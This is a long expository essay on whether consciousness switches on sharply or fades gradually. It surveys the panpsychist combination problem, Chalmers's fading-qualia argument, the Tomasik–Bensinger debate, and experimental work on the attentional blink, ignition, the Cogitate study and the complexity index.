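Panpsychism faces the combination problem, the difficulty of explaining how simple minds could combine into one complex mind. William James illustrated it by imagining twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, and he argued that no consciousness of the whole sentence results. Someone who hears a chord, however, has a single experience of several notes, so a person isn't just a collection of conscious particles. A panpsychist has to explain where that single experience comes from.

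The combination problem also leaves panpsychists with a threshold, as the example of the scattered brain suggested. Even if every particle in a doorbell has a tiny amount of experience, most panpsychists would deny that the doorbell has a mind of its own, so they still need a boundary between wholes that have minds and wholes that don't.

The intuition about the dim light applies to wholes as much as to particles. Either there is something it is like to be a worm, beyond whatever it is like to be each of its particles, or there isn't. A worm that is a borderline case of having its own point of view is no easier to imagine than a borderline conscious snail. Panpsychists who relied on this intuition to reject borderline cases of consciousness can't consistently accept borderline cases of a whole having its own point of view. But if the line is sharp, adding one connection can turn billions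 of separate minds into one, which is no more believable than one connection producing experience where there was none.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs avoids positing a first conscious whole by letting minds combine very freely, perhaps so freely that any collection of particles counts as conscious. Roelofs uses "intelligent subject" for roughly the systems people ordinarily think of as conscious, and acknowledges that the term is vague. On this view, everything has some experience, but the kind of mind people recognise in one another still has no exact starting point. Integrated information theory, by contrast, posits exact boundaries between minds.

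Panpsychists can still claim to avoid one difficulty, since they don't have to explain how experience first arose from matter that had none.

### Dave, Joe and Robot

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips provides another series on which to test these views. The series from doorbell to person changes how systems are organised, but this one changes only what they consist of. Mogensen sets out the argument in detail. Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. At each step in the series, a silicon chip that does exactly the same job takes the place of one of his neurons. The last member of the series is Robot, whose brain is entirely silicon. Every member behaves just as Dave does. If Robot isn't conscious, Chalmers sees two possibilities:

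- **Suddenly disappearing qualia:** a single replacement takes someone from vivid experience to none. Chalmers rejects this because it would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any other, at an arbitrary point.
- **Fading qualia:** experience gradually becomes weaker. Joe, who is halfway along, sees pale pink and murky brown where Dave sees bright red and yellow, and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe sincerely reports bright colours and loud noise. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational being with no malfunction could be so wrong about his own experience.

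Chalmers concludes that Robot is conscious, and argues separately that Robot's experiences would also be just like Dave's. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe does have a malfunction, because his introspection gives completely wrong results. In Block's view, Chalmers begs the question if he calls Joe healthy just because Joe's parts do the same jobs as Dave's.

Chalmers says that his argument isn't a sorites. He doesn't assume that one replacement can never end experience, and he seems to allow that it might take someone from a very faint experience to none. But he does assume that every member of the series either definitely has some experience, vivid or faint, or definitely has none, just as a light, however dim, is either on or off. He has also said that he finds borderline cases of consciousness implausible.

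Mogensen replies that Joe might be a borderline case without having a faint experience. Suppose that consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only nervous tissue can make up a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is indefinite whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, it becomes indefinite whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience.

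A small example shows how this works. Suppose that Dave's brain has 1,000 neurons, and that the acceptable ways to make "brain" precise require a minimum of between 401 and 600 natural ones. That gives 200 possible definitions:

| Natural neurons left | Definitions on which the vivid experience is present |
|---|---|
| 600 or more | all 200 |
| 500 | 100 |
| 400 or fewer | none |

Nobody in this series has a dim experience on any of the definitions. The borderline members are like lamps that are either at full brightness or off, with no fact about which. The point that a dim light is still on therefore doesn't count against Mogensen's view. The view is still hard to believe, because it implies that when Joe has 500 natural neurons left, it is indefinite whether he is enjoying an exciting game or experiencing nothing at all.

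Epistemicists can't use this reply, because they believe there is a hidden boundary at which one replacement ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this wouldn't be absurd either. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the brain process that carries an experience might deteriorate while everything the experience represents remains vivid.

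Sebastián and Martínez defended suddenly disappearing qualia in 2024 with a mathematical model, which Mogensen discusses. *H* is the vividness of a person's experience, *L* depends on the number of active neurons, and *H* changes over time at this rate:

*LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

The rate is zero, and vividness therefore stays constant, when *H* is 0 and also at a stable level where *H*² = (1 + √(1 + 4*L*))/2. This level of *H* is 1 when *L* is 0, and drops to about 0.71 as *L* falls to −0.25. Below −0.25 the stable level no longer exists, and *H* falls towards 0. A tiny loss of neurons can therefore take someone from fairly vivid experience towards none.

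Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows this equation. He adds that *H* still passes through every intermediate value as it falls, and that nothing in the model makes the fall rapid in any ordinary sense. If *L* is −0.26, for example, *H* starts to fall from 0.71 at only about 0.007 per unit of time. It then approaches 0 without ever reaching it. Taken literally, the model implies that experience keeps getting dimmer but never ends.

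Mogensen's own reply depends on the assumption that the parts of a conscious brain aren't conscious by themselves. Suppose chips first replace all the neurons that process vision. If the rest of the brain could support hearing and thought on its own, Joe would have no visual experience but would insist he could see the game. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that each part of an experience exists only because it belongs to a pattern that spans the brain. Victor Lamme's theory casts doubt on this assumption, since it holds that local feedback may be enough for visual experience.

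Even if the assumption is false, people with Anton syndrome make a mistake much like Joe's, because they are blind but insist they can see. Mogensen says Chalmers has to explain why Joe's mistake would be so much harder to believe. An obvious difference is that people with Anton syndrome have brain damage, whereas every part of Joe's brain still does its job. But Block would say that Joe's introspection has failed too.

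## Consciousness as a loose category or as a working machine

Brian Tomasik and Rob Bensinger agree that consciousness is a physical process with no extra ingredient, but they draw opposite conclusions about the series from doorbell to person. Tomasik thinks "conscious" is a loose category like "table", so everything in the series resembles the clear cases at least slightly. Bensinger suspects that consciousness is more like a steam engine, which doesn't run at all without enough of its parts. They argued about this in the comments on Bensinger's *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong.

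### Illusionism

Both start from illusionism or something near it. Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers describe it, doesn't exist but seems to, because of how brains represent themselves. Luke Muehlhauser explains it with the blind spot in his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving. The eye has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves it, yet people don't notice a gap in what they see. Vision isn't continuous there, so scientists only need to explain why it seems to be. Muehlhauser thinks they likewise only need to explain why experiences seem to have an intrinsic quality that no description of brain mechanisms could capture.

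Illusionists differ over how much they deny. Muehlhauser holds that there really is something it is like to be a person, but that people are wrong about some of its properties. Strong illusionism denies that phenomenal consciousness exists at all. Kammerer treats it as one of two options for anyone who believes that minds are ordinary material processes and that introspection misrepresents experience. Some of these disagreements may be about words. The Sentience Institute notes that one person may reduce consciousness to other phenomena while another drops the word and talks only about those phenomena, and that both describe the same world.

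Illusionism weakens the argument from the dim light because it denies that experience is an extra ingredient. Matthew Barnett wrote in the LessWrong discussion that no "magical consciousness juice" lights up some parts of physics and leaves the rest dark. Illusionism also weakens the case for panpsychism. Bensinger thinks that if experience is partly an illusion, nobody needs to put it into all matter to explain where it came from.

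### A category like "table"

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious with asking whether a rock is really a table. A wooden object with four legs that people eat at is clearly a table. A flat rock on a beach usually isn't, but picnickers might sit beside it and put their lunch on it. Once we know the rock's shape and how people use it, there is nothing more to learn about whether it is a table, and we can only decide whether to call it one. Tomasik thinks the same is true of consciousness, although people feel that there must be an objective answer.

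He pictures every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, so that similar things lie close together. Tables form one cluster and conscious minds form another. No object is infinitely far from either cluster, so he finds it plausible that everything resembles a conscious mind to at least a tiny degree. Even an atom has a trace of "tableness", since atoms and tables both have mass and recoil when something hits them. Muehlhauser calls this kind of panpsychism "an uninformative special case of pan-everythingism about everything".

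The rule for converting distance into resemblance determines whether everything scores above zero. Suppose an object at distance *d* from the centre scores 1/(1 + *d*). An object at distance 1 then scores 0.5, an object at distance 99 scores 0.01, and nothing scores zero. If the score instead starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of distance until it reaches zero, everything at a distance of 10 or more has no resemblance. The picture of clusters gives no reason to prefer the first rule.

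Resembling something to some degree is also different from being that thing to some degree. A horse is like a zebra in most ways, but nobody says that a horse is mostly a zebra. Tomasik could answer that ancestry separates horses from zebras and that nothing similar separates conscious systems from the rest, but Bensinger doubts the second claim.

One objection to the resemblance view is that people can define consciousness by pointing to their own experience. Adriano Mannino told Tomasik that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and that *this* is what he means by the word. Tomasik replies that pointing works for electrons because all electrons are alike. Minds differ, so a person who means exactly "this" excludes every other mind, and one who means "this and anything similar" has to decide how similar another mind must be.

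Tomasik thinks defining consciousness by a list of examples runs into the same trouble, since most of the examples come from human beings. If a computer had been taught only to tell deciduous trees from evergreens, nothing it had learned would settle how to classify a dandelion. Schwitzgebel has used the release of growth hormone as an example of a clearly nonconscious process, but Tomasik finds it plausible that the brain processes controlling hormones are about as sentient as a snail.

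In an essay on the boundary between conscious and unconscious processing, also published on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes an injury in 24 steps. Someone buys a map, drops a tack while hanging it, and steps on the tack three days later. Nerve signals travel up the leg, and at step 14 information about the damage spreads through much of the brain. At step 15 the person realises that their foot hurts, and at step 17 they cry out. Workspace theorists would place the start of the pain at step 14, higher-order theorists perhaps at step 15, and someone who thinks that consciousness requires speech at step 17.

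Tomasik asks why the signal has to reach the whole brain. A smaller group of neurons can still affect its neighbours, and even a single neuron combines its inputs and either "broadcasts" a pulse or stays silent. He finds no step at which the nervous system does something wholly new.

### The steam engine

Bensinger asks whether consciousness is like mass, which even the smallest pieces of matter can have a little of, or like a machine, which either works or doesn't. He leans towards the machine, and uses the piston steam engine as an example. Steam from boiling water pushes a piston along a cylinder, and a valve then releases the steam so that the piston can return. Bensinger grants that the category has imprecise boundaries, because steam engines vary in design and some other machines are quite similar, but the parts have to work together in a specific way. He writes that there are "sharp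 (though not atomically sharp) jumps" between a rock and an engine, where the machine begins to work at all.

Bensinger then tries to explain why consciousness might look more gradual than it is. His example is a woman who loves piston steam engines more than anything else but has no idea what is inside them. She might decide that all complex machines, or even all objects, are piston steam engines to some extent. She can't picture a small change breaking an engine, because she can't picture the parts. If she opened one, she would find many parts that stop the engine when they are slightly out of place. Bensinger thinks people are in her position with consciousness and should therefore distrust their sense that it fades away smoothly.

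This is a good reason for caution, but ignorance can make a boundary look sharper than it is, as it did with living things before biologists understood cells. So not knowing how the mechanism works is also a reason to distrust the impression that consciousness is all or nothing.

Bensinger guesses, with little confidence, that consciousness evolved in response to language. Once our ancestors could describe their thoughts and past actions in detail, they were under pressure to tell a consistent story about themselves, and this may have led their brains to represent a single overall state. He puts the chance that chickens are conscious at 10% to 40%.

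In an exchange that Bensinger included in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Sam Rosen objected that this requires a big step between apes and humans, while evolution tends to be gradual. He thinks it more likely that pigs already feel pain and hunger and that humans merely learned to talk about them.

### How far to generalise

Tomasik answered that the steam engine example doesn't settle how broadly to apply the word "consciousness". Someone who points at a piston steam engine and says they love "that thing" might mean that particular engine, all piston steam engines, all engines, or machines in general with a strong preference for those most like this one. "This thing going on in my head" is ambiguous in the same way. On the narrowest reading, it excludes other people and even the speaker's own future self, whose brain will have changed. Almost everyone generalises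 further, and Tomasik sees no single correct place to stop. He points out that human communication depends on very complicated and peculiar processes, but we still say that other animals communicate.

Barnett raised a similar worry, and Bensinger replied that most psychological terms are poorly defined, yet this doesn't lead us to expect that rocks repress their emotions a little or that cucumbers direct their attention at something. Tomasik was willing to say that such statements do apply to a vanishing degree. For example, the chemical bonds in a rock hold back atoms that would move more freely in a liquid.

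The reply is consistent, but it shows that calling everything slightly conscious is not very informative on the resemblance view, since a rock is slightly conscious only in the sense that it also slightly represses its emotions. Claims about large differences in resemblance are more informative, and on these Tomasik's views are less extreme than his remark about rocks suggests. He accepts that the animal versions of some human abilities, such as playing chess or writing poetry, are negligible. He also gives about a 25% chance that chickens almost entirely lack the features he would care about most in human consciousness.

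Barnett expected a "gentle drop-off" from the clearest cases of consciousness, and gave two reasons to doubt that consciousness is like an engine. First, people who know little about steam engines can still say what they do, but people don't agree on what consciousness does. Second, he described the brain as a kludge, or clumsy patchwork, and doubted that it contains one coherent engine. Bensinger drew the opposite conclusion from the patchwork, arguing that an untidy machine has more arbitrary details than a tidy one, so fewer other things are likely to match it.

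### Adding features up or needing them all

Barnett then explained that he had meant the boundaries are fuzzy, and he contrasted tables with hydrogen atoms. A hydrogen atom that loses one of its essential properties is no longer a hydrogen atom, but a table can change in several ways and still be a table. He suggested an additive model, in which each feature contributes some "tableness" and no feature alone makes something a table or prevents it from being one. He had similar intuitions about consciousness but wasn't sure of them.

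Bensinger answered that he pictures consciousness as a Rube Goldberg machine "designed by a very confused committee of terrible engineers". Some parts can be removed without harm, but the machine won't work without many of the others.

Suppose that consciousness has five components, such as memory, attention and a self-model, each with a strength between 0 and 1. In the additive model, the overall level of consciousness is the average of the five strengths. If consciousness is instead like a machine that needs all five components, we can model the level as the product of their strengths.

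| Strength of the components | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| all five at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all five at 0.8 | 0.8 | about 0.33 |
| all five at 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.03 |
| four at 1 and one at 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The product drops steeply but never jumps. If one part weakens by 0.001, the product falls by at most 0.001. The drop is steeper when there are more parts. With 100 necessary parts, the product is about 0.37 if each is at 0.99, but only 0.006 if each is at 0.95. A scientist who could test only a few systems might easily mistake this drop for a sharp threshold.

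These numbers support Bensinger on how far consciousness extends. A creature with half of every component could have only 3% of the result, and a creature that lacked one component completely would have none, however closely it resembled a person in other ways. So even if the underlying features fade gradually, it doesn't follow that worms and rocks must be a little conscious.

St Jules, who made a similar argument about electrons, defended the view that consciousness is very widespread in the same discussion. St Jules suggested that every component of a successful theory will probably be present almost everywhere to a tiny degree. If all five components are at 0.01, their product is one in ten billion, which is still above zero. St Jules was less confident that the components would also fit together in the right way.

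Bensinger concedes to Tomasik's side that there is no exact point at which the machine starts to work, since he says that his jumps aren't atomically sharp. The continuity argument rules out only a jump across a single tiny step, so Bensinger's steam engine is compatible with its conclusion.

Counting any product above zero as consciousness would still give an exact line, but the first system past it would have almost no consciousness, which is the Luminous Penny View again. Friction could instead set a threshold below which an engine doesn't turn at all. Like the threshold for self-sustaining bursts of activity in a network, this one is exact only in theory, because friction in a real engine varies slightly from one stroke to the next. Near the threshold, the engine might turn over a few times and then stall.

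Bensinger offers some evidence that suffering, at least, needs many parts of the brain to be working, though he calls it speculation. People who have had near-death experiences or taken drugs rarely report agony, even though their brains were working very abnormally. This may be partly because people prefer pleasant drugs. He also notes that dreams are often frightening but seldom painful.

Steven Byrnes suggested a different explanation for the dreams. A sleeping brain may invent sights and sounds but not signals from inside the body, because it still needs accurate ones to control things like digestion and temperature. Bensinger agreed that this weakened his argument. Tomasik quoted a paper reporting pain in about 1% of healthy people's dreams and about 30% of the dreams of patients in severe pain. These figures fit Byrnes's explanation, since the patients' bodies were sending real pain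 signals.

Bensinger's other evidence is that how much people suffer depends heavily on their frame of mind. Tomasik replied that a factor can change the amount of suffering without being necessary for it. If an injury would normally produce suffering of −10, the right frame of mind might add 7 and leave −3. The evidence fits this additive model at least as well as it fits a model in which suffering requires every part.

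Even if human consciousness fails when one part fails, that part needn't have been essential in our ancestors. Early fish with lungs also had gills, so their lungs were a useful extra, but people can't live without lungs. A brain process could have a similar history. Removing it from a person might end all experience, even if simpler animals had some experience before it evolved. This also partly answers Rosen, because a machine that needs all its parts can evolve through small steps alone.

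### Muehlhauser's comparison with life

In his report on which kinds of beings are conscious, Muehlhauser assumes from the start that the boundary is fuzzy. He compares "conscious" with "life" and contrasts both with "water", which is sharply defined as H2O. Scientists came to identify life with a set of features, including metabolism, reproduction and cellular organisation, rather than the vital force many people had expected. A virus is a borderline case because it has genes and evolves, but has no metabolism of its own and can reproduce only inside a cell.

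He expects consciousness to be fuzzy both between individuals and within them. As a teenager, he sometimes twisted an ankle while playing basketball and felt the pain only five seconds later, when play had stopped. He thinks what his nervous system did during those five seconds was probably unconscious, but allows that some part of his brain may have experienced the injury before "he" became aware of it. He doubts that information usually enters consciousness as cleanly as data enters a computer's memory, though he thinks it conceivably could.

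The report states these views as background assumptions and doesn't argue for them at length. Muehlhauser is quite confident about illusionism but only moderately confident about fuzziness. Even with a fuzzy boundary, he tentatively concluded that insects are unlikely to be conscious, and that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be. He admitted that his probabilities were "made-up".

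Life also shows that a category can have fuzzy edges even if its clear examples work like machines. A cell that loses its outer membrane soon dies rather than becoming slightly less alive, yet no exact line separates living things from complicated chemistry. Consciousness could be similar, which may be why Bensinger says he shares Muehlhauser's intuitions, while Barnett places himself between Muehlhauser and Tomasik.

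### Whether there is anything left to discover

Tomasik largely accepts that if "conscious" is a loose category, scientists could never discover whether a snail is conscious. He compares the word with "justice". Once people agree on a definition, how just a society is becomes a factual question, but the facts don't determine which definition to use. In his work on suffering, he is willing to define conscious emotions as whatever physical processes he cares about morally. On this view, the only thing left to discover about the snail is what its nervous system does.

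The philosopher Jacy Anthis holds a similar position. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism* (2022), a blog post about his work, Anthis points out that biologists don't agonise over the line between life and non-life. He recommends that scientists study specific capacities, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on them, and judging things good or bad. He doesn't want people to stop using the word "consciousness".

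Bensinger thinks there is something important to discover about consciousness. A crude robot can make people feel sorry for it without having any of the mental processes that matter, and he calls it a wide-open empirical question whether dogs have those processes. He expects the question "is there something it's like to be that dog?" to need revision as science advances, but he thinks it is about a real difference inside the dog's head.

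Anthis complained that Bensinger rejected every concrete definition and left only vague gestures at something ineffable. Bensinger replied that consciousness could have a concrete definition, but that people should break it down into components before they confidently claim that an animal has it. The comparison with engines is weak here, as Anthis's complaint suggests. An engineer can check whether an engine is running because everyone knows what an engine does, but there is not yet an agreed account of what consciousness does.

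Muehlhauser's answer lies between these. Scientists can study the processes that people now call consciousness without first settling what the word means, just as Antonie van Leeuwenhoek studied microbes in the seventeenth century without first working out what people meant by "life". Unlike Tomasik, Muehlhauser refuses to define consciousness by what he cares about, because that mixes a scientific question with a moral one. But he expects the concept to break up into many capacities that vary separately, which would leave little point in arguing about where to draw the line. People might then abandon the word, as chemists abandoned "phlogiston", or give it a new definition, as they did with "life".

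All of them accept that there are facts about what each nervous system does. They disagree about whether those facts will form a pattern that makes one way of using the word "consciousness" clearly better than the others. Research could settle that disagreement. If the components of human consciousness depend on one another and fail together below a certain level, it would be reasonable to say that consciousness ends roughly there. If they fade separately, and in a different order in different animals, we would have to choose where to draw the boundary. Tomasik expects the second result, but he admits that the everyday concept might match a real division in nature "to a surprising degree".

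## Does awareness in the human brain switch on abruptly?

Whether awareness arrives all at once is easiest to test in humans, because people can say what they have just experienced. Experimenters usually show a word or picture that is so hard to see that viewers notice it only some of the time. Viewers should report seeing it clearly or not at all if awareness begins abruptly, but many reports should fall in between if it increases gradually.

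### Words lost in the attentional blink

People often miss the second of two targets in a fast stream of items if it appears within about half a second of the first, a lapse called the attentional blink. Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used it in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004). Participants rated the visibility of each target word on a scale that had 21 positions, with labels only at the ends, according to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*. The ratings clustered near the two ends. Participants either identified a word shown during the blink as well as they did one shown outside it, or failed to detect it at all.

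In 2005 Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded electrical activity at the scalp during the attentional blink. Seen and missed words produced the same early responses over the visual areas, at 96 and 180 milliseconds. The recordings diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and by the late waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, the difference was all or none. Dehaene (2026) still used these results in his lectures at the Collège de France.

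Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, found another abrupt change using masking, in which a second image follows the target and can hide it. Viewers perceived the target only when the two images were more than about 50 milliseconds apart.

People who rate a word have to make a decision about it, and perhaps only that decision, not awareness itself, is all or none. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* by playing faint sounds to people who, in some sessions, had no task. Even without a task, the same sound set off late, sustained brain activity on some trials and not on others. Activity on the two kinds of trial diverged about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound.

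### How ignition divides the outcomes

Dehaene explains the late jump by ignition, which happens in four steps:

1. Signals sweep forward through the sensory areas, whether or not the person goes on to see the word.
2. If the signals are strong enough, they excite neurons with long connections that link distant areas, including the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.
3. These neurons send signals back, which strengthen the activity that excited them.
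4. Above a certain level the activity keeps itself going and spreads. Below that level it dies away.

A simple rule shows why there are two outcomes. Let *x* be the level of activity, from 0 to 1, and suppose that at each step it becomes 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Activity that starts at 0.49 falls to 0.485, then to about 0.478, and is below 0.001 after twelve steps. Activity that starts at 0.51 rises at the same pace, ending above 0.999. Someone who measured only the final levels would find two groups with nothing between them.

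But both runs pass through intermediate levels on the way, so ignition supports a sharp threshold less than it first seems to. It explains why few trials end at those levels, but the perfectly sharp phase transition that Schwitzgebel discusses would have to eliminate them.

### Brief glimpses

Other experiments have found many intermediate reports. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists several, including one from Sergent and Dehaene's own 2004 study, in which people gave medium ratings to masked words but mostly not to words in the attentional blink. A follow-up by other researchers found medium ratings for words in the blink as well. People have also given such ratings to masked shapes, moving dots and faint stripes.

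The scale may be part of the reason. If only the ends have labels, viewers must decide for themselves what position 12 means, and some may stick to the ends. Overgaard (2006) responded to Sergent and Dehaene in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* by comparing methods of report.

The main alternative is the Perceptual Awareness Scale. *Seeing without Seeing?* describes how the scale's designers showed people triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and let them choose their own way of rating clarity. Everyone chose a scale with several points, and they generally agreed on four: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". A weak glimpse meant that the viewer sensed something was there but had no idea what it was.

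*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* argues that the wording of the standard descriptions is ambiguous. For example, "clear experience" covers both experiencing the image unambiguously and having no doubt about one's answer, and a viewer could have one without the other.

Even taken at face value, the ratings show degrees of clarity, not borderline cases of consciousness. In a borderline case, it would be indefinite whether the viewer had even a weak glimpse, and the scale has no point for that. A weak glimpse is definitely an experience. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold can therefore put it between "not seen" and "weak glimpse" and accept that experiences above it vary in clarity.

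### Wrong answers and weak signals

Some researchers have people reproduce what they saw instead of rating it. A participant might see a coloured square and then pick its colour on a wheel. Someone who saw the square usually picks a colour close to the right one, while someone who missed it could pick any colour. Over many trials, the answers form a cluster around the right colour and a flat scatter of guesses. If awareness is all or none, a harder task should produce more guesses without widening the cluster, whereas the cluster should widen if awareness fades.

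*The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports the first pattern. The delay between two targets affected how likely people were to perceive the second one, but not how precisely they represented it.

In *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues used the same kind of analysis and found both patterns. People had partial knowledge of the second target when the first target made them spread their attention over more than one location, but showed no sign of it when their attention covered a single location.

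But a wild answer need not be a pure guess. Suppose every square leaves a signal of some strength, with random noise added. If the signal is weak, the noise will often produce a completely wrong answer that looks like a guess, even though the signal wasn't zero. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* tested a model of this kind on 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including masking and the attentional blink. The model also allowed for how people perceive differences between stimuli. It accounted for all four sets of results with a single continuum, and it fitted data from earlier studies better than the all-or-none models those studies had used.

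This removes much of the support that wild answers seemed to give to the idea that awareness switches on abruptly. It doesn't prove that experience fades, since a continuous signal might still have to reach an exact level before any experience occurs. It also doesn't explain the divided brain recordings.

### Whether the task decides

The results may differ partly because the experiments set people different tasks. In *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, Windey and Cleeremans (2015) treat awareness as sometimes gradual and sometimes abrupt. On the levels-of-processing hypothesis, it is more gradual for simple features, such as colour, and more abrupt for meanings, such as whether a number is large or small. Sergent and Dehaene used words, which have meanings, and this might explain why they found an abrupt change when experiments with shapes found a gradual one.

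The evidence is mixed on whether awareness switches on abruptly. *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing* compared children aged five and six with older children and found no difference between the lower-level and higher-level tasks in how gradually subjective awareness emerged. When measured by correct answers, the emergence was more gradual in the higher-level task, the reverse of the usual prediction. Kiefer and Kammer (2017), in *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, suggest that noise alone does not explain the conflicting results, and that how awareness emerges depends on the context.

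Workspace theorists have another explanation for intermediate ratings, the partial awareness hypothesis. A word's colour, shape and meaning might each become conscious separately. Even if each is either fully conscious or not conscious at all, a viewer who is conscious of the colour and shape but not the meaning would give the word an intermediate rating. The more features a stimulus has, the more gradual awareness of it would appear.

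### A steep curve that looks like a switch

In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2026) measured how steeply awareness of a scene rises with its contrast. They showed volunteers a faint indoor or outdoor scene for a tenth of a second, at one of eight contrast levels from 3% to 24%, with a ring of letters on top. The volunteers first said whether the ring contained an X or an N, then whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and then rated how clearly they had seen it. The other letters in the ring were all Os in the easy version and a mixture of letters such as K and F in the hard version.

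For each of the 25 people in the final analysis, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the average rating to the contrast *x*:

rating = *a* + (*b* − *a*) / (1 + e^((*c* − *x*)/*d*))

Here *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest average ratings, *c* is the contrast at which the curve is halfway up, and *d* determines how gradual the rise is. The average *d* was 0.018 with the easy letters and 0.029 with the hard ones, so awareness rose more gradually when the letters took up more attention. The curve climbs from 10% to 90% of its height over a range of about 4.4*d*, which is about 8 percentage points of contrast with the easy letters and 13 with the hard ones.

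Now compare the easy-letter curve with an invented one that has the same midpoint, a contrast of 8.4%, but a *d* of only 0.001. The table shows how far up each curve is at five of the contrasts in the experiment:

| Contrast | *d* = 0.018 | *d* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 0% |
| 6% | 21% | 0% |
| 9% | 58% | 100% |
| 12% | 88% | 100% |
| 15% | 98% | 100% |

The steep curve is 27% of the way up at a contrast of 8.3%, halfway up at 8.4%, and 73% of the way up at 8.5%. The experiment would have missed these intermediate values because the steps between its contrasts were too large. To the nearest whole number, its results would look exactly like those of a switch that turns on somewhere between 6% and 9%. A logistic curve has intermediate values for any *d* above zero.

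A smooth curve does not prove that awareness emerges gradually, because these curves average many trials and an abrupt switch can produce a smooth average. Suppose each trial has an exact contrast at which the scene becomes visible, but this contrast varies from trial to trial as attention wanders. Near the midpoint of the curve, the viewer will then see the scene clearly on half the trials and not at all on the other half, so the average rating will be in the middle even though no single rating is.

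Kumar and Srinivasan's data don't look like this, because people often chose "brief glimpse" on individual trials. They chose it more often at 9% contrast than at any higher contrast, and more often with the hard letters than with the easy ones. But *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* warns that a shallow slope can't show that awareness itself is graded. A person who reports a brief glimpse may be weakly aware of the scene or fully aware of the little that got through, and current methods can't distinguish the two.

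### What the Cogitate test found about ignition

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of these two theories. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance with neutral researchers, who then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while the researchers measured their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

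Workspace theorists predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, and again after it disappeared, because the viewer's experience changes both times. In between, the brain would store the information without sustained activity.

The evidence supported the first half of this prediction better than the second. Among the 31 epilepsy patients in this analysis, 123 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted response both when it appeared and when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A less restrictive search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted.

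The prefrontal cortex also seemed to carry too little information. From its activity, a computer could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% for areas further back. The prefrontal electrodes picked up no sign of which way a face was pointing, although the viewers could see it. If ignition broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, that information should have been in the prefrontal cortex.

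The results also challenged integrated information theory, which predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted. The researchers didn't find this synchronisation. Some activity in those areas did last as long as the picture was shown, but only at 25 of 657 electrodes.

These results make it harder to argue that prefrontal ignition switches on every experience, since viewers noticed the blank screen without any sign of ignition. But they don't show that awareness is gradual. Every picture was easy to see, so the study didn't compare seen pictures with missed ones and couldn't test the jump at 270 milliseconds. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

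### Sleep, anaesthesia and the complexity index

Someone who misses a word is still awake and conscious of other things. Losing consciousness altogether is a bigger change, and researchers have looked for a tipping point there too.

*Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (2025) reports an abrupt transition into sleep. The distance between a person's brain activity and its sleeping pattern shrank until it reached a critical value, after which the brain moved quickly into a stable sleeping state. This point doesn't match the standard stages of sleep and can come while a technician would still score the person as awake. The result is good evidence of an abrupt change in the brain, but people dream, so falling asleep doesn't necessarily end experience.

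The perturbational complexity index is a more direct attempt to measure whether someone is conscious. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* explains the procedure:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for 300 milliseconds.
2. Researchers estimate which parts of the cortex responded and when, and write the result as a table of ones and zeros.
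3. They compress the table with an algorithm like those that shrink computer files. The less it shrinks, the higher the index.

The index is low if only one small area responds or if the whole cortex responds in unison, because the table is then repetitive. It is high if different areas respond in different ways while still affecting one another. The index ranges from 0 to 1, and according to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, researchers generally take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

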